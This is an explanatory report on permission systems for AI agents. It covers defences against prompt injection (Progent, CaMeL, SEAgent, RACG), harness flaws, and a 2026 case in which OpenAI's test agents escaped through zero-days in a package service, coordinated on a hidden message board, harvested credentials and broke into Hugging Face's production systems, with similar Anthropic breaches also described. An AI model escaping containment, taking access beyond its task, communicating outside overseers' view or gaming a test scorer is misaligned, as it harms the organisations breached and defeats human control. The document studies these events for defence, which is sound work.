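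r must be the chance that the limit fails once a break-in has happened. If the limit fails 10% of the time when tested separately but shares a kernel with the tool's other defences, r might be 0.26, as in the earlier example, and the expected loss would be 5.9 instead of 2.9. If every break-in uses a flaw that also removes the limit, r is 1 and the limit does not reduce the expected loss.

The formula can also be used to compare adding a permission limit with shrinking the attack surface. Halving q to 0.1 without adding a limit reduces the expected loss to 10. Adding a limit without halving q gives a lower expected loss than that if r is below about 0.47. Doing both, with r at 0.1, reduces the expected loss to 1.45.

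With q at 0.2 and r at 0.1, the average damage is 2.9, but an attacker still has a 2% chance of causing the full damage of 100. A company that could not survive that loss needs to consider this chance as well as the average.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, that is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

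This formula is a reasonable first estimate for barriers whose behavior varies between attempts, such as an AI model's refusals. The attempts are still not fully independent, since a model may handle one wording badly every time and another well.

The formula is misleading when every attempt meets the same unchanged software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails on a particular input will always fail on it under the same conditions until someone fixes the fault. Likewise, if a request to the mirror doesn't trigger a flaw, sending exactly the same request a hundred more times under the same conditions won't trigger one either. A "1% chance" that an exploit works may only mean that the attacker is unsure whether the software has the right flaw, which the first attempt would reveal.

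A determined attacker will try different approaches. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sandbox has a flaw the attacker can exploit. If it does, each new approach finds the flaw with probability 0.05, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. With that probability, the simple formula gives a 78% chance of success after 100 attempts. The true figure is just under 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the sandbox has no flaw the attacker can exploit. AI that searches faster lets the attacker approach that 30% limit sooner, and AI that can exploit more kinds of flaw raises the limit. An update can also raise it by adding code with new flaws.

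Running identical software creates a different risk for a company with many agents. Suppose the company has 1,000 identical sandboxes, each with a 1% chance of having a flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws were independent, about 10 sandboxes would be vulnerable. Because all of them run the same software, there is instead a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is 10 in both cases, but identical software makes it far more likely that every sandbox is vulnerable at once.

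### Detection as a race

A second barrier with an exploitable flaw can still be useful, even if an attacker will eventually get past it. It needs to delay the attacker long enough for the defenders to notice the first break-in and respond, for example by stopping the agent and cancelling its token. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* treats response time as a property of a protection system, distinct from its reliability and independence.

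A simple model assumes that neither side becomes more likely to finish as time passes. If the attacker needs *a* hours on average to pass the next barrier and the defenders need *d* hours to respond, the attacker gets through first with probability:

d ÷ (a + d)

With a = 10 and d = 2, that probability is about 0.17. If the attacker uses AI to cut the average to one hour, it rises to 0.67. To bring it back to 0.17, the defenders would have to respond in 12 minutes on average. An attacker who already has a working exploit for the second barrier may need only seconds, which leaves the defenders almost no time to respond.

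The result can replace r in the expected-loss formula. Suppose the limit is certain to fail if the attacker has enough time. Without detection, r is 1 and the expected loss is 20. With the ten-hour and two-hour averages, r is 0.17 and the expected loss falls to about 4.2. The 4.2 figure assumes that the defenders detect every break-in. If they never detect 30% of break-ins, the attacker gets past the limit about 42% of the time and the expected loss is 8.9.

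A failure that defeats a barrier can also defeat the detection that supports it. If the coding agent's activity logs are stored only on the host, an attacker who escapes the sandbox may be able to delete them before anyone looks. They may also be able to block a shutdown command that has to pass through the harness on that host. Sending the logs to another machine as they are written, and cancelling the token at the code-hosting site, would avoid both problems.

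## How well do permission systems built for AI agents work?

In tests, permission systems designed for agents stop nearly all the prompt injections that succeed without them. They also lower the share of tasks that agents complete, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. The tests assume that the harness and the tools work correctly, so they don't measure protection against zero-days.

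### Why a fixed list of permissions fits badly

Users describe an agent's task in ordinary language, and the access it needs may become clear only during the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. It then finds an instruction in the list to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent now needs to read other emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.

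A fixed list would have to include all those rights from the start, plus the rights for any other task the user might set. That would make it too broad to block attacks, but a list written for one task would lack rights the next one needs. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that hand-written access rules quickly become inadequate because agents' plans change as they learn new facts.

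Changing permissions during the work creates a different problem, because by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. One of the recent emails might contain an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Like the to-do list, it would arrive in an email and call for more access. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and working out new permissions each time the user gives an instruction. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned so far.

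The rules also have to distinguish actions by what they do. Some agents operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't separate archiving a message from paying a bill. The systems below instead control named tools, such as one for sending email, and ordinary code can check the inputs to those tools.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

Progent checks each request that an agent makes to its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding a tool when the inputs meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. It works in four steps:

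1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. In the to-do example, this policy allows only a search for the one email.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.
3. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's output, which could contain an injection. If a change might be needed, the model reads the output and drafts a new policy.
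4. A solver, which is a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. Progent automatically adopts a policy that adds no permissions. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance.

Progent adopts a new policy without approval only if the old policy already allowed every tool call the new one allows. In the example, adding permission to post on Slack needs approval, but limiting those posts to the user's own account does not. Adding permission to forward the inbox would also need approval, even if the injection had caused the model that drafts the policies to propose it.

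Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Progent reduced the rate at which agents carried out injected instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

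In both tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't block anything, and the low attack rates depended on the language model writing good policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion of it, the attack rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to steer the agent towards a particular hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because booking a hotel is within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop in task completion of up to 7 percentage points. Some of that paper's authors also developed a competing defence.

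### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses one language model to plan the work and another to read untrusted material. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
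2. An interpreter, which is software that runs the program, calls the tools. The planning model never sees the notes.
3. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can spoil the summary but can't make this model send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can check it against security rules before each tool call. For example, a rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it.

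The policy therefore consists of the program and the data rules, and the interpreter enforces both. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. But the program alone doesn't protect the values passed to each step. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program correctly includes a payment, but the account number comes from the bill, so only a data rule can stop a payment to the wrong account.

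In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives subtasks to specialist agents. They adapted AgentDojo to these systems and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. With CaMeL in every agent, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They used no data rules, so the drop comes from separating the plan from the data.

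In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. After the researchers made agents pass such text through a separate channel that the planning model can't read, no attack succeeded.

The averages combine very different results for different models. With CaMeL, attack success fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that other attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. The strongest models already resist almost every attack in a fixed test set like this one, so the test can't show how much a permission system would help against better attacks.

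CaMeL's main drawback is the number of tasks it prevents agents from completing. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. These losses occurred even though the researchers had added a description of each tool's output format.

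Other tests also found that agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences, and CaMeL caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly written attack cases. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but agents using it completed only 27.5% of tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of tasks.

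Some of this loss comes from how these systems are designed. Progent can handle the emailed to-do list if someone approves the extra permissions. With CaMeL, an email can't add steps to the program, so the user might have to read the list and request each item separately.

### SEAgent: rules on the flow of information

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every program regardless of what the program requests. Their system, SEAgent, works as follows:

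1. Before the agent starts, each tool gets labels. These record whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases get labels too. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.
2. During a task, SEAgent records which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another.
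3. Before a tool runs, a decision engine compares this record with its rules. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive write and execute actions if information from an unvetted external source has reached the agent making the call.
4. The engine allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

A missing rule in Progent therefore stops the agent from doing part of its job, which the user will probably notice, but a missing rule in SEAgent leaves an action unblocked, and nobody may notice until an attacker uses it.

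SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different test set, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The AgentDojo result therefore doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the same rules would block. For example, the rule in step 3 could stop the coding agent from uploading its work after it read an unvetted web page, even if the page was harmless.

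In another version of the API-Bank test, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks in which the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. The label would prevent these false alarms, but attackers could exploit it because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### RACG: hiding risky tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes RACG, a system that controls which tools the model can see. RACG shows only the tools needed for the next step towards the goal. It also hides a risky tool, such as one for sending email, until a trusted step has recorded authorisation, for instance after the user confirms the recipient. The software that runs the tools must refuse calls to hidden ones.

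Iyer and Suresh Babu built a simulated test set, RiskGate, with 100 tools and 182 tasks. They ran 240 attack trials on each of seven models and compared RACG with a filter that selects tools by usefulness and ignores risk. The attacker got the model to call a risky tool in 25% of trials with the simpler filter and in none with RACG. The agents still completed every task that needed an authorised risky action, but used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that models process.

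The zero result follows from the design, since a model can't use a tool that the software won't run. The defence fails if an attacker can control authorisation. For example, if text in an email can record that the user has confirmed a recipient, that text can make the tool available.

| System | What the policy limits | What enforces it | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
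| Progent | Tools and their inputs | Code between the agent and its tools | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Loss of up to 7 points in a separate test |
| CaMeL | The steps of the plan and where data can go | An interpreter | 12.9% to 0.2% on a multi-agent AgentDojo | Average loss of 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench |
| SEAgent | Paths that information takes between tools | A decision engine | 39.14% to 0% on AgentDojo | Loss of 4.7 points in correct tool calls on API-Bank |
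| RACG | Which tools the model can call | The software that runs the tools | 25% to 0% on RiskGate | No loss on tasks needing authorisation |

The rows don't rank the systems, because the tests used different models, tasks and attacks.

### What the tests measure

All these tests measure whether text in an email, web page or other source can get an agent to do something its user didn't request. None includes an exploit against the software around the model. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker can change what the agent reads but can't modify the agent itself. Ji and colleagues assume the tools come from a trusted supplier, while Iyer and Suresh Babu assume the attacker can't bypass the software that enforces the tool list.

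These assumptions are reasonable in a study of prompt injection, but a zero-day can break them. Like any check on tool calls, Progent can't stop malicious code that has taken over an approved tool such as the installer. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo therefore doesn't predict what would happen after such an exploit.

Even for prompt injection, the results probably overstate how well these systems work. Ma and colleagues found that fixed test sets often overestimate protection, although systems that restrict actions held up better than those that filter text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether defences such as Progent and CaMeL would withstand strong attackers who know the rules and adapt to them.

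### Flaws in the harness itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for the kind of flaw that these tests leave out. They studied OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use the command line, files, browser and stored passwords. The project published 602 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them and sorted the flaws into five main classes:

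- **Prompt handling:** outside text reaches the model as if it were a trusted instruction, or gets into the agent's stored memory.
- **Tool and skill execution:** text from the model or a user makes the harness run an unintended command or load an unsafe add-on.
- **Permission and isolation:** a tool or add-on can reach files or other resources beyond its limits.
- **Network and communication:** the harness contacts an address it shouldn't, or exposes passwords in its logs.
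- **Authentication and authorisation:** the harness doesn't properly check who is making a request or what they may do.

The most common specific type of flaw, with 77 advisories, was a way to bypass an authorisation check. Many of the flaws were therefore in the code meant to enforce permissions. The advisories rated 146 of the 446 flaws high or critical in severity.

The study also found that local agents such as OpenClaw run every component with the user's full privileges on the host. The code that writes logs has as much access as the code that runs commands, and no internal boundary limits the damage from a flaw in either. OpenSSH had a similar weakness before its developers moved most of its code into an unprivileged process.

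Automated scanning finds only some of these flaws. The researchers wrote detection rules based on the 229 older advisories and tested them on the 217 newer ones. Two standard scanners found 21.7% and 13.8% of the newer flaws on their own, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the added rules. The scoring was lenient, because a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a success. When the researchers manually checked 50 warnings about OpenClaw's current code, only six were correct.

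The 446 advisories show that a harness can contain hundreds of flaws, including many in its own permission checks. They all come from one project, so they don't show how common such flaws are in other harnesses, but anyone relying on a tool-permission system should still assume that the harness around it may have zero-days.

### Two failures that need no flaw in the enforcer

**Data can leave through an approved service.** *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, a prompt injection can still make it send sensitive data out in an ordinary-looking message. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, and the Cowork uploads followed the same pattern. Permissions should therefore cover a specific use of a service instead of the whole service. An email rule should cover the recipient and the source of the data, as CaMeL's data rules can. One of SEAgent's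 rules stops an agent from sending any email once it has read highly sensitive personal data. This prevents such leaks by email, but it also stops the agent from emailing a medical form to the user's own doctor.

**A trusted program can act on files the agent wrote.** Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported that a coding agent's output can lead to a sandbox escape when a program outside the sandbox reads it. The agent has permission only to write files, but its authority includes whatever other programs do because of those files. Software outside the sandbox should therefore treat the agent's files as untrusted, even when they look like part of the user's project. The company could run the coding agent's builds and tests in a separate sandbox and stop the agent from changing any settings file that programs on the host apply automatically.

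### Combining tool permissions with a sandbox

Tool permissions can take the user's task into account, while a sandbox also restricts code that never makes a tool call. The table compares them for an agent that has both:

| What goes wrong | Tool permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction asks for a payment the task doesn't need | Can block the call | Doesn't help if the agent may use the payment service |
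| A malicious package takes over the installer | Don't help, because its code makes no tool calls | Limits the files and connections it can reach |
| The agent makes a harmful change to the repository it is working on | Don't help, because the task requires edits | Doesn't help, for the same reason |
| An attacker takes over the harness | Fail if the check runs inside the harness | Fails if the harness runs outside the sandbox or can turn it off |

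The last row describes a shared failure, in which each component may work correctly on its own but the agent is unsafe because the code connecting them is wrong. In many agents, the harness checks the tool call, decides whether to run it in the sandbox and passes it the file names. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sandbox doesn't help if the harness directs a tool to a location outside the sandbox. Permission rules also don't help if the harness runs an add-on's setup code before checking the rules.

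A company can reduce this dependence by moving some checks out of the harness. Progent can run as a library inside the agent's software or as a separate proxy. An attacker who takes over the harness could probably disable the library, but would need another flaw to change the rules in a well-isolated proxy. However, the proxy can't check built-in tools whose calls don't pass through it. The operating system or a virtual machine has to limit those tools, and the harness should run inside those limits without permission to change them.

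## What happened in 2026 when AI agents broke out of their test environments?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached the internet by exploiting zero-days in a service they had permission to use. They entered Hugging Face's systems through two more flaws, but most of the access they then gained came from stored credentials and overly broad rights. Several narrower limits held. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. Its agents got out without a zero-day because a misconfiguration had left the test systems connected to the internet.

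### The limits OpenAI intended

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working exploits for flawed software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model both took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack.

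Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet access. It installed software through JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many jobs in the research environment shared one Artifactory credential. An agent's permissions were meant to let it do little more than work on its task and fetch packages.

Artifactory itself had much wider access, including an internet connection for fetching public packages, and it did not keep its users' activity separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents could leave one another messages with "the minimal permissions needed to install packages". OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on one improvised message board,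 and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Tighter permissions could hardly have prevented the messages while the agents still needed packages, but giving each agent its own copy of Artifactory might have.

### Warnings from April to July

The first known case of an agent writing a file to Artifactory dates from 20 April. OpenAI later reconstructed what followed:

- **8 May:** An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed.
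- **12–13 May:** Another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which created the first message board.
- **26 May:** Agents got online through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message board activity and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run used a zero-day to turn the shared credential into administrator access. They then created their own accounts.
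- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable. While investigating the outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service.

Some research jobs also had permission to browse the web through a separate caching service. On 26 May, agents with that permission found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face, so permission to browse also let them make changes on other companies' sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July attack.

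Many of these episodes began with a task the agent couldn't complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were therefore most likely to look for a way out when they couldn't solve a task by permitted means.

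On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory. It removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and restricted the kinds of request they could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The leaders of incident response did not yet know how important the message board was, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

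Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the service came back online, an agent used a different zero-day in Artifactory to reach a public website.

The incident's most direct evidence on how far narrower permissions help comes from Artifactory, where OpenAI had reduced what agents could do. This probably slowed them down. Their attempts to regain administrator access failed on 9 July and succeeded only on 13 July, with another zero-day. But the rebuilt service still had an internet connection and still ran a lot of code that agents could reach. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for a later Artifactory version credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. With that many flaws in one service, closing the known route was unlikely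 to be enough to stop the agents.

### Why the network block failed

On 9 July, two agents separately took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. Those controls had to allow traffic to Artifactory, so the agent exploited that service and reached the internet through it.

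Other agents had been online since 8 July, before either takeover. A stronger sandbox would not have closed their route.

OpenAI relied on Artifactory to keep agents off the internet, stop them from working together, and supply packages that other jobs could trust. These limits looked separate, but they all depended on one flawed service. Agents had already used the message board to work together, and from 9 July they attacked the package supply. They used a zero-day to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement.

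The models' training also did little to stop them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks.

### A known flaw and a leftover key

On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents noticed a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw on the machine running an Artifactory container. Unlike the zero-days in Artifactory, this flaw was already known, and the agents downloaded a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine.

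Agents from another internal model got administrator access to Artifactory that day without finding a new flaw in it. Earlier agents had left a stolen signing key, and the material needed to use it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. The later agents used the key to issue themselves an administrator token. Agents also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's cloud clusters (a group of machines managed together). They read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

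The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the active tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the secrets and took over the machine.

OpenAI says that this activity inside its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 20 July, while following up the alert about its internal activity, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack.

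### What flaws and excessive rights gave the agents at Hugging Face

Once online, the agents collected credentials that other people had exposed. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and used it as a base for the attack.

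Hugging Face uses programs called workers to automatically process the datasets that its users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a worker reveal its stored secrets. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw to run their own commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator and host-level access across several clusters.

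Hugging Face published its own account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through that account step by step. Its analysis makes it possible to separate the software flaws from the mistakes in permissions and credentials:

| What the agents gained | What made it possible | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
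| Cloud keys and a database password | A flaw in dataset processing, and secrets stored with the worker | Software flaw and stored credentials |
| The ability to run commands on workers | A second flaw in dataset processing | Software flaw |
| The cloud identity of the machine under a worker | Workers could request the machine's own credentials | Excessive access |
| Full control of that machine | A storage program's account could start containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule blocked highly privileged ones | Excessive rights |
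| 136 keys at once | Hugging Face kept them together in one object | Stored credentials |
| Administrator access to two clusters within one second | Several clusters shared one account with top-level rights | Excessive rights |
| 181 device registrations on the company's private network | A network key was among the 136 | Stored credential |
| The power to issue valid identity tokens | A signing key was among the harvested secrets | Stored credential |

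The shared account belonged to a connector, a program that links internal tools to the clusters. In its report, as quoted by Delinea, Hugging Face admits that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker" and that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". According to Delinea, the agents reached most of the clusters where the account had these rights. OpenAI reports narrower access, listing administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another.

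Delinea, which sells products for managing credentials, divides the attack into twelve steps and describes "ten of them" as reads of credentials. That count is too high, because the ten include the original upload and the step in which the agents first ran code. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* makes the more careful claim that, after the agents first ran code, nearly every step used credentials that the systems accepted or rights that Hugging Face had already granted.

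An overly powerful account is also a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, and trackr.live calls it an "authorization defect". But its difference from a zero-day matters when planning a defence, because the owner can't list the zero-days in its dataset processor but can list which accounts have administrator rights and which programs store long-lived keys. Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses, according to extracts skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents differed in how many paths they tried, taking about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which led nowhere.

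### The limits that held

One agent took temporary credentials from the machine a worker was running on. By themselves, the credentials gave it fairly narrow permissions. It could view that machine and its containers, but the system refused its requests for cluster secrets and wider listings.

Agents could also use credentials of this kind to request new tokens from the cluster for other accounts, including that of the storage program that could start containers anywhere. The cluster granted those requests as designed. A review of only the machine's direct permissions would have missed most of what an attacker could do with these credentials.

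Delinea lists several other limits that held at Hugging Face:

| Limit | What it blocked | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's rights in the cloud | Every attempt to change cloud resources | Moderate, because the agents sent the destructive requests as trial runs |
| Access rules for the credential store and cluster keys | 84 operations | Good, although other stolen credentials still gave wide access |
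| A private connection and a list of approved addresses | Any connection to the main production database | Good, although the agents tried only twice |
| Rules on what automated builds may run | A takeover of the company's build system | Mixed, because OpenAI reports that agents did get one build to send a network signal |
| A list of web addresses that the dataset loader may contact | Every attempt to fetch the machine's credentials through the loader | Good for web requests, but the rule did not cover files stored on the worker |

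None of these limits relied on anyone noticing the attack. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but did not rate them serious enough to alert the on-call team. Staff later cut the agents' access and ended the attack.

Modal's platform also held. The agents had full control inside one customer's container, but Modal confirmed that they did not get past its isolation.

The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test and its solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also read an internal database but did not change it, and downloaded four private code repositories.

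Permission limits explain only part of this. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of what the agents could reach was of little use for either goal. An attacker looking for customer data or money might have done far more with the same access, though that is an inference.

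Accounts differ on how the agents used tokens forged with the signing key. According to Delinea, investigators saw the agents use them only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file was related to the test, but the same token would have passed the permission check for any more sensitive file it covered.

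### Which other limits might have changed the outcome?

The refusals are documented, and so is the fact that OpenAI's early July fix did not keep the agents offline. Any claim about limits that neither company had in place is an inference, and some of these inferences are better supported than others.

In OpenAI's case, a package service with a fixed stock of packages and no internet connection would probably have closed the route the agents used on 8 July. Agents could still have exchanged messages through the service, and they might have found another way out, since two of them took over virtual machines the next day. However, the outbound controls blocked the one direct attempt to get out that OpenAI describes after those takeovers.

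OpenAI might also have prevented the attack by stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June and keeping the test offline until it understood what had happened. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The delay may also have made the later attack more likely because OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. That model's agents set up the new board in July.

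At Hugging Face, separate connector accounts would almost certainly have prevented one stolen credential from opening several clusters. It is much less clear whether they would have stopped the agents, because the agents could have read all the credentials together if Hugging Face had stored them in the same object.

Delinea considers the workers' access to the machine's credentials the most important thing to have blocked, because it let an attacker who controlled one worker take on an identity with wider access. That is plausible, but the agents had already taken other keys from the worker, and they repeatedly returned to old leads when a path failed. Blocking that access would have forced them to look for another route, and it is unclear whether one existed.

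OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which checks models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack, so this is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert also has to lead to action, and the alert on 27 June did not.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

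On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every job in the research environment to use a microVM, at first with no outbound network access. It cut the jobs' access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that an attacker may take over any single job, service or machine. Its main parts are:

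- **Virtual machines:** High-risk or untrusted code from models must run inside a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **Two network layers:** One set of controls works at the sandbox and another, independent set works at the level of the cluster. Neither a job nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
- **Restricted supporting services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that remains within an agent's reach.
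- **No indirect internet access:** High-risk jobs may not reach the internet even through another service. Some may use a service that supplies stored copies of online material.

The ban on indirect access matters most for the failure on 8 July. Even two independent network layers would have let the traffic through if both had approved Artifactory. The new rule limits the agents' authority as well as their permissions. The service that supplies stored material could still have a zero-day, but how much that helped an attacker would depend on whether the service also had a live connection the attacker could use.

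Virtual machines are a better answer to the kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July, because they give each sandbox its own kernel.

OpenAI is also using its own models to look for flaws in its research systems and test whether the limits still work. It wants its monitoring system to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. That would be much faster than the response on 19 July, but at Hugging Face the agents gained administrator access to two clusters within a second of using the connector's credential.

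In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its coding product could reduce the rate at which agents tried to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%, without blocking any actions by force. But the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate might leave a few that try, and one that succeeds can share its method with the others.

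Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing and blocked containers' access to the machines' cloud credentials. It also began rebuilding the connector, added stricter rules on which containers may start, and improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes. The company replaced credentials throughout its infrastructure, even on clusters the agents never reached, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution.

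This clean-up is another reason to limit permissions. Delinea argues that when many systems share long-lived credentials, the owner can't prove what an attacker didn't reach, so has to replace everything. Narrow credentials that expire quickly would probably have shortened the investigation and made the repairs cheaper, though they would not have fixed the flaws in the dataset processor.

### Anthropic's incidents, and cases at Meta and Google

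The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Delinea, Anthropic found that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

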